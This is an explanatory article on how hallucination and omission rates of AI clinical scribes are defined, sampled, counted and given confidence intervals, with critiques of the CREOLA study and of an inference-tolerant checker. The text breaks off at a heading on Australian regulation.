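# Measuring Hallucination and Error Rates in Generative AI Used in Clinics and Other Workplaces

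## What an error rate counts and how outputs are sampled

The error rate of a generative AI system is the share of its output that reviewers judge to be wrong. Hospitals, law firms and public bodies look at these rates when they choose a product or decide how closely staff must check its work. Published figures range from fewer than one severe error in 100,000 to errors in nearly every output. Some of that spread reflects real differences between products and tasks, but a large part arises because reviewers sample different outputs, define error differently and divide by different totals.

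Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Its text can be fluent but wrong because this training includes no explicit check that each claim is correct, as Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Halluscoring 2026*, a contest for software that detects false answers in Arabic.

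An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation, or reads its transcript, and drafts the clinical note. Many notes follow the four-part SOAP structure: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the clinician measures or finds on examination), Assessment (the diagnosis) and Plan (what happens next). The clinician should then correct the draft and sign it. The draft error rate measures errors before this check, and the residual error rate measures those left in the signed note. How far the residual rate falls below the draft rate depends on how carefully the clinician reads.

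### Errors against a source and errors about the world

Suppose a woman telephones her doctor. She has had a dry cough for two weeks and no fever, honey has not helped, she takes ramipril every day, and penicillin gives her a rash. The doctor says the ramipril is probably causing the cough, tells her to stop it and take losartan instead, and books a blood pressure check for the following week. An AI scribe drafts this note:

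> **Subjective:** Dry cough for two weeks, no fever. Known high blood pressure. Takes ramipril daily.
> **Objective:** Chest clear.
> **Assessment:** Cough probably caused by ramipril.
> **Plan:** Continue ramipril and start losartan. Blood pressure check next week.

"Chest clear" is a fabrication because it adds a finding with no basis in the call. The doctor could not listen to the patient's chest by telephone. "Continue ramipril" is a contradiction because the doctor said the opposite. Both are unsupported statements, meaning that the source does not back them, and most studies call them hallucinations. Leaving out the penicillin rash is an omission. The note also leaves out the honey, but few doctors would want it there, so any count of omissions depends on someone's judgment of what was relevant. Nobody said "known high blood pressure", but the drugs and the planned check make it a fair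 guess, and reviewers disagree about whether such an inference counts as unsupported.

Commercial scribes make errors of all these kinds. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three products. Some notes of telephone calls recorded examination findings. One note recorded that the patient's knees were not red or swollen, although the clinician had found both redness and swelling. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. This error could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

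If the woman on the telephone does have high blood pressure, that line of her note is true but still unfaithful to its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. It notes that other researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two indistinguishable. The stricter standard goes back to research on automatic summaries, where *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document.

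The distinction affects which sources a reviewer needs. Some hallucinations can be detected from a system's input and output alone, as *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) explains, while others require additional information. A reviewer can check most of a clinical note against the transcript, but has to look up the law or the news to check a legal or news answer.

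Technical papers often sort hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they don't always define these labels the same way. Intrinsic usually means that the output conflicts with its source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as added content that nobody can verify against the source, while *The Map of Misbelief* defines it as a failure of knowledge that the model should have acquired in training. Alansari and colleagues use "hallucination" for fabricated, unsupported and factually incorrect claims alike. Two studies can therefore both report a "hallucination rate" but count different things.

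Counting omissions also requires a reference that defines what the note should have contained. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) compares AI notes with notes that therapists wrote. A therapist's statement can be missing from the AI note because the model dropped it, or because it was never in the recording and the therapist saw it, measured it or read it in the patient's chart. A study that uses the clinician's note as its reference counts both as omissions, while one that uses the transcript counts only what the model dropped.

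### Material errors

Most readers care more about a wrong drug than a wrong adjective. Auditors have long had a rule for deciding which errors matter. The IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting standards, treats information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts.

Clinical studies use a similar test, based on the doctor's decision instead of the investor's. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had reviewers mark an error as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Fox and colleagues call an error "critical" only if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety. "Continue ramipril" meets both definitions, because the patient could end up taking two drugs when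 the doctor meant to replace one with the other. Both definitions are based on potential consequences, so an error can count even if nobody was harmed or the clinician caught it.

The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the standard for auditors in the UK, warns against looking only for errors that are large on their own, because smaller misstatements can be material in aggregate. The two clinical tests above leave out this part of the auditing rule and grade one error at a time. A note with six minor errors can therefore contain no material error, even if the six together would mislead the next doctor.

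Whether an error is material also remains a matter of judgement. Auditors often start from a number, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and adjust it for the circumstances. Clinical reviewers have at best a written description to start from. Fox and colleagues graded errors against a written rubric, and when a physician regraded 20 of them, the physician gave 16 the same grade and four a higher one.

### The unit of counting

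Take 100 notes of 30 sentences each. Reviewers find 45 unsupported sentences, spread over 30 of the notes. Three correct rates follow.

| Unit of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 45 of 3,000 sentences | 1.5% |
| Errors per note | 45 errors over 100 notes | 0.45 per note |
| Notes with at least one error | 30 of 100 notes | 30% |

A vendor could report the top row and a critic the bottom one, and both would be accurate. A reader can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the errors are distributed across notes. The 45 sentences with errors could fall in as few as two notes or as many as 45, so an error rate of 1.5% of sentences is compatible with anything from 2% to 45% of notes containing an error.

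Longer notes can also lower the error rate per sentence without reducing the number of errors. If the product wrote 60 sentences per note and made the same 45 errors, its rate would halve to 0.75%, but doctors would have just as many errors to catch, in more text. Some studies split notes into single claims instead, which corrects for long sentences but not for long notes. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, the clinicians' notes contained 19.1 claims on average and the AI notes contained 36.9.

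Omissions need a different denominator because a missing statement has no sentence in the note to count. Asgari and colleagues divide unsupported sentences by the number of sentences in the notes, and omissions by the number of sentences in the transcripts. The two percentages therefore cannot be added together, or compared directly to see which error is more common, even though they come from the same consultations.

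An error count depends on the rule for what counts as one error. Fox and colleagues counted 618 verified findings in 565 notes, or 1.09 per note, but only 31.3% of the notes had any finding, and one note had 18. They searched each note twelve times for different kinds of failure, so the same mistake could be counted twice. When they grouped findings that a single correction would fix, the count fell to about 265. They use the share of notes with at least one finding as their headline figure because double counting does not affect it.

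### Which outputs the reviewers see

Reviewers rarely read every output, so they check a sample. The set they sample from is the sampling frame, and the error rate applies only to that set. If the frame is last month's signed notes, the rate excludes errors in drafts that doctors gave up on and rewrote from scratch.

A random sample gives every output in the frame the same chance of selection. A stratified sample first divides the frame into groups and then draws a chosen number from each, usually to get enough of a rare kind. Suppose a clinic has 8,000 visit notes and 2,000 telephone notes, and errors occur in 10% of the visit notes and 40% of the telephone notes. A reviewer who draws 100 of each will find errors in about 25% of the sample. The clinic's overall rate is 16%, because telephone notes make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the clinic's notes. The reviewer can still estimate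 the overall rate from this sample by weighting each group's error rate by its share of the clinic's notes.

Often there are no real-world proportions to use for weighting the groups in a sample. Fox and colleagues reviewed notes from four groups of consultations. The share of notes with at least one verified error ranged from 13.5% for one set of scenarios they wrote themselves to 43.4% for recorded UK primary-care consultations with actors as patients. The overall share of 31.3% depends on how many notes each group supplied, and weighting the groups equally would have given about 26%. Fox and colleagues say the pooled figure does not estimate the share in any wider population of consultations.

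A convenience sample consists of whatever material is easy to obtain, such as notes from doctors who volunteered, answers that users complained about, or recordings in a public dataset. It can show that a product makes a certain kind of error, but it is a poor guide to how often the error occurs, because nobody knows how the sampled outputs differ from the rest.

### How much a rate could move by chance

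Even with proper random sampling, a second sample would give a somewhat different error rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Many AI evaluations omit the interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

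The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and n is the number of outputs. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the problem was worse in smaller samples.

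They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. Wilson's method finds every true rate that would leave the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error from the candidate true rate instead of the observed one. That condition is a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

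With errors in 30 of 100 notes, p̂ is 0.30 and z² is 3.84. The numerator is 0.30 + 0.0192 ± 1.96 × √(0.0021 + 0.000096), or 0.3192 ± 0.0918. Dividing by 1.0384 gives an interval from 21.9% to 39.6%. A sample of 100 notes is therefore too small to distinguish a product that errs in a quarter of its notes from one that errs in a third.

The choice of formula matters more when samples are tiny. A physician checked 21 of Fox and colleagues' findings and upheld 20 (95.2%). The textbook interval would run from 86% to 104%, although a rate cannot exceed 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 77.3% to 99.2%. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, recommends the Wilson method partly because its lower limit cannot fall below zero. If a sample of 100 notes contains no errors, the Wilson upper limit for the error rate is 3.7%.

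All of this assumes that the outputs are independent, and often they are not. Three notes of one mumbled consultation are likely to go wrong together, and so are sentences within a single note. Such a group, called a cluster, carries less information than the same number of unrelated items. Bowyer and colleagues give a standard correction, which enlarges the standard error when items in the same cluster tend to err together. In the example of 3,000 sentences, if 15 notes contain one unsupported sentence each and 15 contain two, the correction raises the standard error of the 1.5% rate by only 11%. If all 45 unsupported sentences are in five notes, nine in each, the standard error nearly triples, and the 3,000 sentences carry about as much information as 350 independent ones. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* sets out an adjustment for surveys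 that replaces n with the equivalent number of independent items. Here, it widens the Wilson interval from 1.1%–2.0% to 0.7%–3.4%.

Another method is to resample whole clusters. Fox and colleagues drew consultations at random from their own set, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times, and recorded how much the rate varied. For the share of notes with an error, this gave an interval of 27.0–35.6%, close to the 27.6–35.3% obtained by treating every note as independent. For the share of suspected errors that remained after their checks, 10.48%, the interval roughly doubled in width, from 9.72–11.29% to 8.9–12.1%, because one consultation could contain many suspected errors. The effect was larger in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models on repeated games. Resampling by cluster widened the intervals for individual models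 by a median factor of 4.1.

These corrections also need a reasonable number of clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered samples, the corrected textbook interval was still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model built for clustered data had the right coverage at every sample size.

### Whether reviewers agree

Intervals of this kind don't account for a reviewer who is unusually strict or lenient. Every count depends on a review standard, the written or unwritten rule a reviewer uses to decide what is an error. Studies commonly have two people review the same outputs, then report how often the reviewers agree.

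Raw agreement flatters reviewers when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 45 of the 3,000 sentences, and 25 of their flags coincide. They agree on 2,960 sentences, or 98.7%. Had they not shared a single flag, they would still have agreed on 97%, simply because both passed most of the text. Cohen's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes as the best-known correction for chance, is

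$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two people who each flagged 1.5% of sentences at random would agree on 97.05% of them, so kappa here is (0.9867 − 0.9705) / (1 − 0.9705), or 0.55. That is a much more sober figure than 98.7%, and it fits the fact that nearly half of each reviewer's flags had no match.

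Kappa is hard to interpret when errors are rare. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), three experts rated conversations between medical students and an AI that played the patient. Their kappa was 0.84 for what the student was trying to do in each utterance. It was close to zero for whether the simulated patient kept to its script, because almost every response did, so the ratings hardly varied. A low kappa in a study of rare errors may mean that the reviewers applied different standards, or only that there were few errors to find.

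The result also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions in use. Under one, each reviewer is assumed to toss a fair coin, which sets P_e at 0.5 and would raise the kappa in the example from 0.55 to 0.97 with no change in the reviews. Cohen's version has drawn criticism, and an alternative from the statistician Kilem Gwet has become more popular in recent years, according to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*. It is safest for a study to print the underlying table, showing how many items both reviewers flagged, how many only one flagged, and how many neither flagged.

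Two reviewers can agree closely on an incorrect count because they can make the same mistakes. This matters most for machine checkers, AI models that look for errors in another model's output. Researchers often show that a checker agrees well with people on a small sample, then analyse its judgements as if people had made them. Arawjo shows that this can produce false findings even when the checker reaches "substantial agreement" with human raters, and recommends using the human-labelled sample to estimate the checker's bias and correct for it.

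## Sentence-by-sentence review of simulated consultations: the CREOLA study

Asgari and colleagues had doctors review AI-written clinical notes sentence by sentence, a method they called CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI). They found unsupported content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. All seven authors worked for TORTUS, a London company that sells an AI scribe to the NHS.

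The transcripts came from PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock primary-care consultations with actors as patients. The team used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to write a note for each of 25 transcripts. Then they changed the prompt or the workflow and generated a new set of notes. They count 18 such experiments, for a total of 450 notes.

### What the doctors counted

Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, two per note. They labelled a sentence in the note a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript an omission if it was clinically relevant and the note left it out. They graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. Where the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience decided.

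Each doctor earned £5 per note for checking about 29 sentences in the note and 110 in the transcript. The review software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document. Asgari and colleagues don't report how often the two doctors disagreed, so readers can't tell how much the counts depend on who did the reviewing.

They sorted the 191 hallucinated sentences into four types. The examples come from the preprint.

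| Type | Meaning | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Content with no evidence in the transcript | 82 | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned |
| Negation | Denial of a clinically relevant fact | 56 | "No other significant symptoms", although the patient reported tiredness and feeling hot |
| Contextual | Confusion of separate topics | 33 | A missed dose of medication, part of the current problem, listed under past medical history |
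| Causality | A cause that the transcript does not state | 20 | Chest pain "possibly stress related", although the doctor had not linked it to stress |

The types overlap. In the preprint, Asgari and colleagues list the same sentence, about a chronic cough "possibly exacerbated by smoking", as an example of both fabrication and assumed causality. In the fabrication example, the reviewer described the assessment as "not explicitly mentioned but accurate". The review standard was strict enough that a correct inference could still count as a hallucination, though a minor one.

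Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 (44%) were major. The doctors also marked 1,712 transcript sentences as omitted, of which 286 (17%) were major. One major omission was that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day. Another was the advice to call straight back if a pregnancy test was positive.

In *CREOLA*, its own account of the study, TORTUS infers that hallucinations carry "significantly more clinical risk" than omissions. This is true of individual errors, since a hallucination was more likely to be major. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Part of that gap may come from the counting, because one missing fact can span several transcript sentences, such as a question, an answer and a confirmation.

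Asgari and colleagues report that major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages match shares of all 191 hallucinations (40, 20 and 10 sentences). They can't be shares of the 84 major ones, because no whole number out of 84 gives 10.5% or 5.2%. If they are shares of all 191, nearly half of the major hallucinations were in the plan, which gives colleagues and patients their instructions.

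### Two denominators

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). There were about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because it is divided by the larger number of transcript sentences. For every 100 note sentences, the doctors found 1.5 hallucinated sentences and 13.2 transcript sentences with omitted content.

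The denominator of the omission rate includes every sentence in the transcript, even greetings, small talk and each "okay". More small talk therefore lowers the omission rate even if the note leaves out the same facts. A rate based only on clinically relevant sentences would be higher, but calculating it would require counting them.

Some later papers use one denominator for both rates. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* reports both rates "across nearly 13,000 clinician-annotated sentences", and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also cites only the 12,999 note sentences. The mistake is easy to make because the original article's abstract gives both rates right after that number.

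### From sentences to notes

Doctors sign whole notes, so they need to know how many errors to expect in each one. Dividing the totals by 450 notes gives these averages:

| Average per note | All | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omitted transcript sentences | 3.8 | 0.64 |

If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences was in a different note, 42% of notes had one, and the share cannot be higher than that. If hallucinations fell independently, with the same probability p in each of a note's m sentences, the expected share is

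$$1-(1-p)^m = 1-(1-0.0147)^{28.9} \approx 35\%$$

According to the published counts, one experiment produced 54 hallucinations in only 25 notes, so at least 29 of them were in a note that already had one. At most 162 notes, or 36%, could therefore contain a hallucination. Treating that experiment separately also lowers the estimate that assumes hallucinations occur independently, from 35% to about 31%. It would be lower still if hallucinations clustered further within notes. So almost a third of notes could contain a hallucination even though only 1.47% of sentences do.

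The same arithmetic implies that about 2% of notes have no omissions and 47% have a major one. Both estimates are probably too pessimistic, because omitted sentences often cluster in the same exchange.

### An average of good and bad configurations

The headline rates describe no single system. They average 18 experiments, several of which nobody would want to use in a clinic. The article gives full counts for only some of them, here combined with one figure from the preprint:

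| Experiment | Hallucinated sentences (major) | Omitted sentences (major) |
|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 9 (4) | 138 (24) |
| 5: list the facts, then write the note | 54 (25) | 235 (47) |
| 8: revised structured prompt | 8 (1) | 84 (10) |
| 11: fixed fields for the record system, revised prompt | 3 (2) | 54 (0) |
| All 18 | 191 (84) | 1,712 (286) |

Experiment 5 produced 28% of all the hallucinations. In that experiment, GPT-4 first extracted separate facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them. The extra step was meant to make the notes more precise, but it made them so much worse that the team did not go on to assess the method's safety. If these notes were of average length, about 7.5% of their sentences were hallucinated, compared with 0.4% in experiment 11. Without experiment 5, the overall rate would fall from 1.47% to about 1.1%.

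Other experiments do not fit the description "AI-written notes of primary-care consultations" well. In experiment 15, GPT-4 added a checking step to a type of note known to contain many errors. Clinicians wrote the notes in experiment 17. Experiment 18 used ACI-Bench, a different public dataset. Asgari and colleagues nevertheless describe all 18 experiments as using 25 PriMock57 transcripts each. The total of 49,590 is exactly 18 times 2,755, which is what counting one set of transcripts 18 times would produce. It is unclear how the ACI-Bench notes fit into that total.

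In a marketing preface to the article, TORTUS refers to "450 simulated NHS consultations", but PriMock57 contains only 57, and the team used 25 of them repeatedly. Notes of the same consultation are therefore not independent of one another. Treating every sentence as independent would give a 95% interval of 1.3% to 1.7% for the hallucination rate, but this ignores the repeated transcripts and is far narrower than the spread between configurations.

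### Whether the revised prompt reduced hallucinations

Asgari and colleagues report that the revised prompt in experiment 8 cut major hallucinations by 75% compared with experiment 3. Each experiment covered 25 notes, and the number of sentences with major hallucinations fell from four to one. TORTUS advertises this result on its website as a 75% "major hallucination reduction".

A difference that small could easily be chance. Suppose the two prompts were equally prone to major hallucinations. Each of the five sentences would then be as likely to come from one experiment as from the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, is

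$$2 \times \frac{\binom{5}{4}+\binom{5}{5}}{2^5} = 2 \times \frac{5+1}{32} = 37.5\%$$

Two equally good prompts would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. In the preprint, Asgari and colleagues also note that minor hallucinations rose from five to seven, a figure that the text of the published article leaves out. The total therefore fell only from nine to eight.

The evidence on omissions is better. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, and by the same calculation, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2.4% of the time. Minor omissions fell from 114 to 74, for which the figure is less than 1%. These probabilities are somewhat too low because omissions cluster, but the improvement is also plausible because the revised prompt instructed GPT-4 to record every important negative finding and to state whether the patient had drug allergies. Reviewers had been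 marking omissions of that kind.

It is harder to tell which change helped. The team aimed to alter one thing at a time, but the revised prompt also had a different template, let the model mark a problem's status as "unknown" and dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". They also used each experiment's results to design later ones and compared prompts on the same 25 consultations, so some of the gain may be specific to those transcripts. A test on the other 32 consultations in PriMock57 would have helped to settle this.

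Experiment 11 had no major omissions, down from 61 in experiment 6, which used an earlier version of the same fixed-field format. Chance can't explain a fall that large. But with only 25 notes, the Wilson interval extends to 13%, so the result is compatible with a major omission in one note out of eight.

This matters for the study's safety scores, which combine the severity of the possible harm with the likelihood of the error. Severity ranges from minor injury to the death of several patients. The lowest likelihood category covers errors that occur less than 1% of the time, and 25 notes are far too few to show that an error is that rare.

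### The comparison with human notes

Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can achieve "sub-human clinical error rates". Their human rate comes from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), which found that notes written by the consulting doctors averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. Those consultations also came from PriMock57, but the human figures include every error, while Asgari and colleagues compare them with figures that include only major errors.

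| Errors per note | Incorrect or hallucinated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' notes, all errors | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Experiment 8, major errors only | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Experiment 8, all errors | 0.32 | 3.4 |
| Experiment 11, all errors | 0.12 | 2.2 |

GPT-4 still does better when all errors count, but its advantage nearly disappears for omissions in experiment 8. Even this comparison is weak, because the two teams measured different things. Moramarco and colleagues had five GPs listen to the recordings, correct each note and copy out the errors. They counted missing medical facts, whereas the CREOLA reviewers counted transcript sentences.

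The five GPs also disagreed a good deal. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. A senior clinician rechecked two of the human notes and found nothing wrong with one. In that note, the GPs had marked conditions that the consulting doctor had inferred but the patient had not stated.

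In experiment 17, the TORTUS team compared human and AI notes more directly. Members of its clinical team wrote notes from transcripts, and reviewers checked them under the CREOLA rules. Asgari and colleagues report that the human notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the AI notes. Since omissions made up most of the major errors in the study as a whole, this result does not support a general claim that GPT-4 wrote better notes than the doctors.

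### What the setting leaves out

The company employed the authors, and the first two experiments used prompts from its product. Its senior clinicians settled the disputed labels, and two of the authors reviewed all the annotations. People with a stake in the results therefore made many of the decisions about what counted as an error and how serious it was. This doesn't show that the counts are wrong, and the team did publish the experiment that failed badly.

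The consultations were also easier than much of real practice. In *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022), seven clinicians held remote consultations with 57 actors, most of them aged 25 to 45. Each actor studied a card with a medical history and a presenting complaint, and the average consultation lasted nine minutes. A developer can use a set like this to find out which of two prompts works better, but can learn little from it about consultations that involve frail patients on a dozen medicines, relatives who answer for the patient, or an interpreter.

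The CREOLA rates also exclude speech recognition errors, because they cover only the step from an accurate transcript to a note. Experienced transcribers typed the PriMock57 transcripts from separate recordings of the clinician and the patient. An AI scribe in a clinic has to produce its own transcript, and its transcription errors can end up in the note. When Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues ran the same recordings through six speech-to-text systems, even the best had a word error rate of about 31%, though newer systems may do better. Fox and colleagues later ran all 57 consultations through commercial scribes.

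The rates measure errors in drafts, since the doctors judged each note as if nobody would correct it. They are also for a 2023 model, and TORTUS has since changed its product. TORTUS's *How we operate as a Class IIa device* describes an AI system that monitors live notes using the study's definitions and another that removes hallucinations before the clinician sees the note. TORTUS displays the live hallucination and omission rates on a wall in its office, but the article does not include them.

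On its website, TORTUS gives one figure from live use, reporting that it removes 92.7% of "detected hallucinations". This is a percentage of the hallucinations that its software found, so it excludes any that the software missed. Calculating an error rate for the notes that clinicians receive would also require the number of notes and the number of missed errors.

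## Whether a reasonable clinical inference counts as unsupported: a test on 100 notes

Under the CREOLA rules, reviewers could mark an inference as a hallucination even when it was correct. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tested how much accepting inferences can change an error rate. They had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised consultations and ran two machine checkers over the notes. The checker that accepted only explicit statements marked 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. The checker that also accepted reasonable medical inferences marked 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators marked.

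They conclude that literal checking greatly exaggerates how often these notes are wrong. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, so the lower rate also benefits their employer. They report only average rates, without the number of claims or a confidence interval.

### The five tiers

Vachhani and colleagues split each note into separate claims, compare them with the facts in the transcript, and sort them into five tiers.

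| Tier | In the consultation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Brand and generic names | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper-stomach pain, use of antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Overreach | Nothing relevant | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated |
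| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | An alcohol-related problem | Hallucinated |

The second checker also had to mark a claim as hallucinated if it contained any of the following:

- a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the consultation
- a diagnosis that the doctor did not state and that the symptoms do not suggest
- a procedure or test that nobody mentioned
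- a detail that contradicts a stated fact.

Vachhani and colleagues do not apply the rule on tests consistently. Their examples of valid claims that the literal checker wrongly flagged include an order for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, in a patient with classic symptoms. But if the doctor never ordered the test, the note is wrong, and a colleague may later look for the result.

### What changed between the two checkers

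Fox and colleagues attribute the fall, from 35.2% to 9.1%, to relabelling reasonable inference as supported. But the second checker differed from the literal one in more than its instruction. It also received reference material for each claim, drawn from standard medical vocabularies, diagnostic codes and lists of drug names. And it searched facts from all four SOAP sections, while the literal checker looked only in the section where the claim appeared.

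Some of the literal checker's verdicts had little to do with inference. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the word "emesis" (vomiting) was not in the transcript, and it flagged lisinopril because the transcript used the brand name Zestril. Few clinicians would defend either verdict. In Vachhani and colleagues' worked example, the two checkers differ on ten claims, five involving synonyms like these and five involving inferences. They don't give the split for all 100 notes. If most of the 26-point fall came from synonyms, the choice doctors argue about, whether to count a reasonable inference as unsupported, would move the rate much less than the headline figures suggest.

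Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction in a test on other notes, and found that the count still changed severalfold.

### Similar averages and different claims

Two reviewers can flag similar shares of claims without flagging the same claims. Vachhani and colleagues describe the second checker's 9.1% as near parity with the annotators' 10.4%. Suppose the notes contain 1,000 claims, of which the annotators flag 104 and the checker flags 91. If all 91 were among the annotators' 104, Cohen's kappa would be 0.93. If none were, it would be −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

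Vachhani and colleagues do not report a claim-by-claim comparison, which is the only way to tell these cases apart. They also don't say how many annotators took part or what rule the annotators followed, although they thank one doctor for checking the notes by hand. If the annotators were told to accept reasonable inferences, a checker with the same instructions could produce a rate close to theirs for that reason alone.

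It is also unclear how many real fabrications the second checker misses. Its instructions tell it to label a claim "hallucinated" only as a last resort, and any checker that flags fewer claims will lower the rate from 35% towards 10%. As evidence that it still rejects fabrications, Vachhani and colleagues list two claims in their worked example, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the sample note they print.

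That note contains unsupported details that their comparison leaves out. It gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as "15 pack-years" (the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years). The transcript gives no age, perhaps because it was anonymised, and the patient said that he had smoked for about 15 years, but not how much. The second checker also accepted "alert, in no acute distress", reasoning that the patient's vital signs were normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

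### "Likely peptic ulcer"

In the worked example, a man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, and his father had stomach problems. The doctor orders a breath test for *H. pylori*, mentions that this bacterium can cause ulcers, stops the ibuprofen and starts him on a drug to protect the stomach lining. The doctor never names a diagnosis. Suppose the AI scribe writes "likely peptic ulcer" under Assessment.

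The case for accepting this line is that the doctor's actions make little sense without it. Doctors don't explain all their reasoning aloud, especially to a patient who has just asked "Is it serious?" If the note contained only what the doctor said, the Assessment section would be nearly empty, and a colleague who saw the man a month later might not know why he had to avoid ibuprofen. The word "likely" marks the diagnosis as unconfirmed, and the doctor can delete the line before signing. Vachhani and colleagues add that penalising such inferences would push developers to suppress them, leaving notes faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete.

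The case against accepting an inference holds even if it is medically sound. Other clinicians read a signed note as a record of what the doctor concluded, but the doctor may have thought acid reflux more likely or wanted to wait for the test results before deciding. Once the inferred diagnosis is in the record, a later reader can't tell the software's guess from the doctor's judgement. The doctor's check before signing is a weak safeguard, because a plausible diagnosis is much easier to overlook than an absurd one.

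Vachhani and colleagues give "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of a valid inference, but they also accept the wording in their sample note, which is only "Peptic ulcer disease". The missing "likely" matters because the doctor had only just ordered the tests, so the consultation supports a suspicion of an ulcer but not a diagnosis.

Another checker that tolerates inference would probably reject the unhedged version. Its instructions appear in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the same team's audit of three scribes. They allow "light synthesis", meaning a conclusion that follows directly from the transcript and that any clinician reading the note would reach. In one example, a doctor has ordered heart tests for a patient with chest pain but made no diagnosis. If the note says "stable angina", the checker should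 flag it, because the tests are meant to establish whether the patient has it. "Peptic ulcer disease" has the same problem.

### Australia's line between a scribe and a medical device

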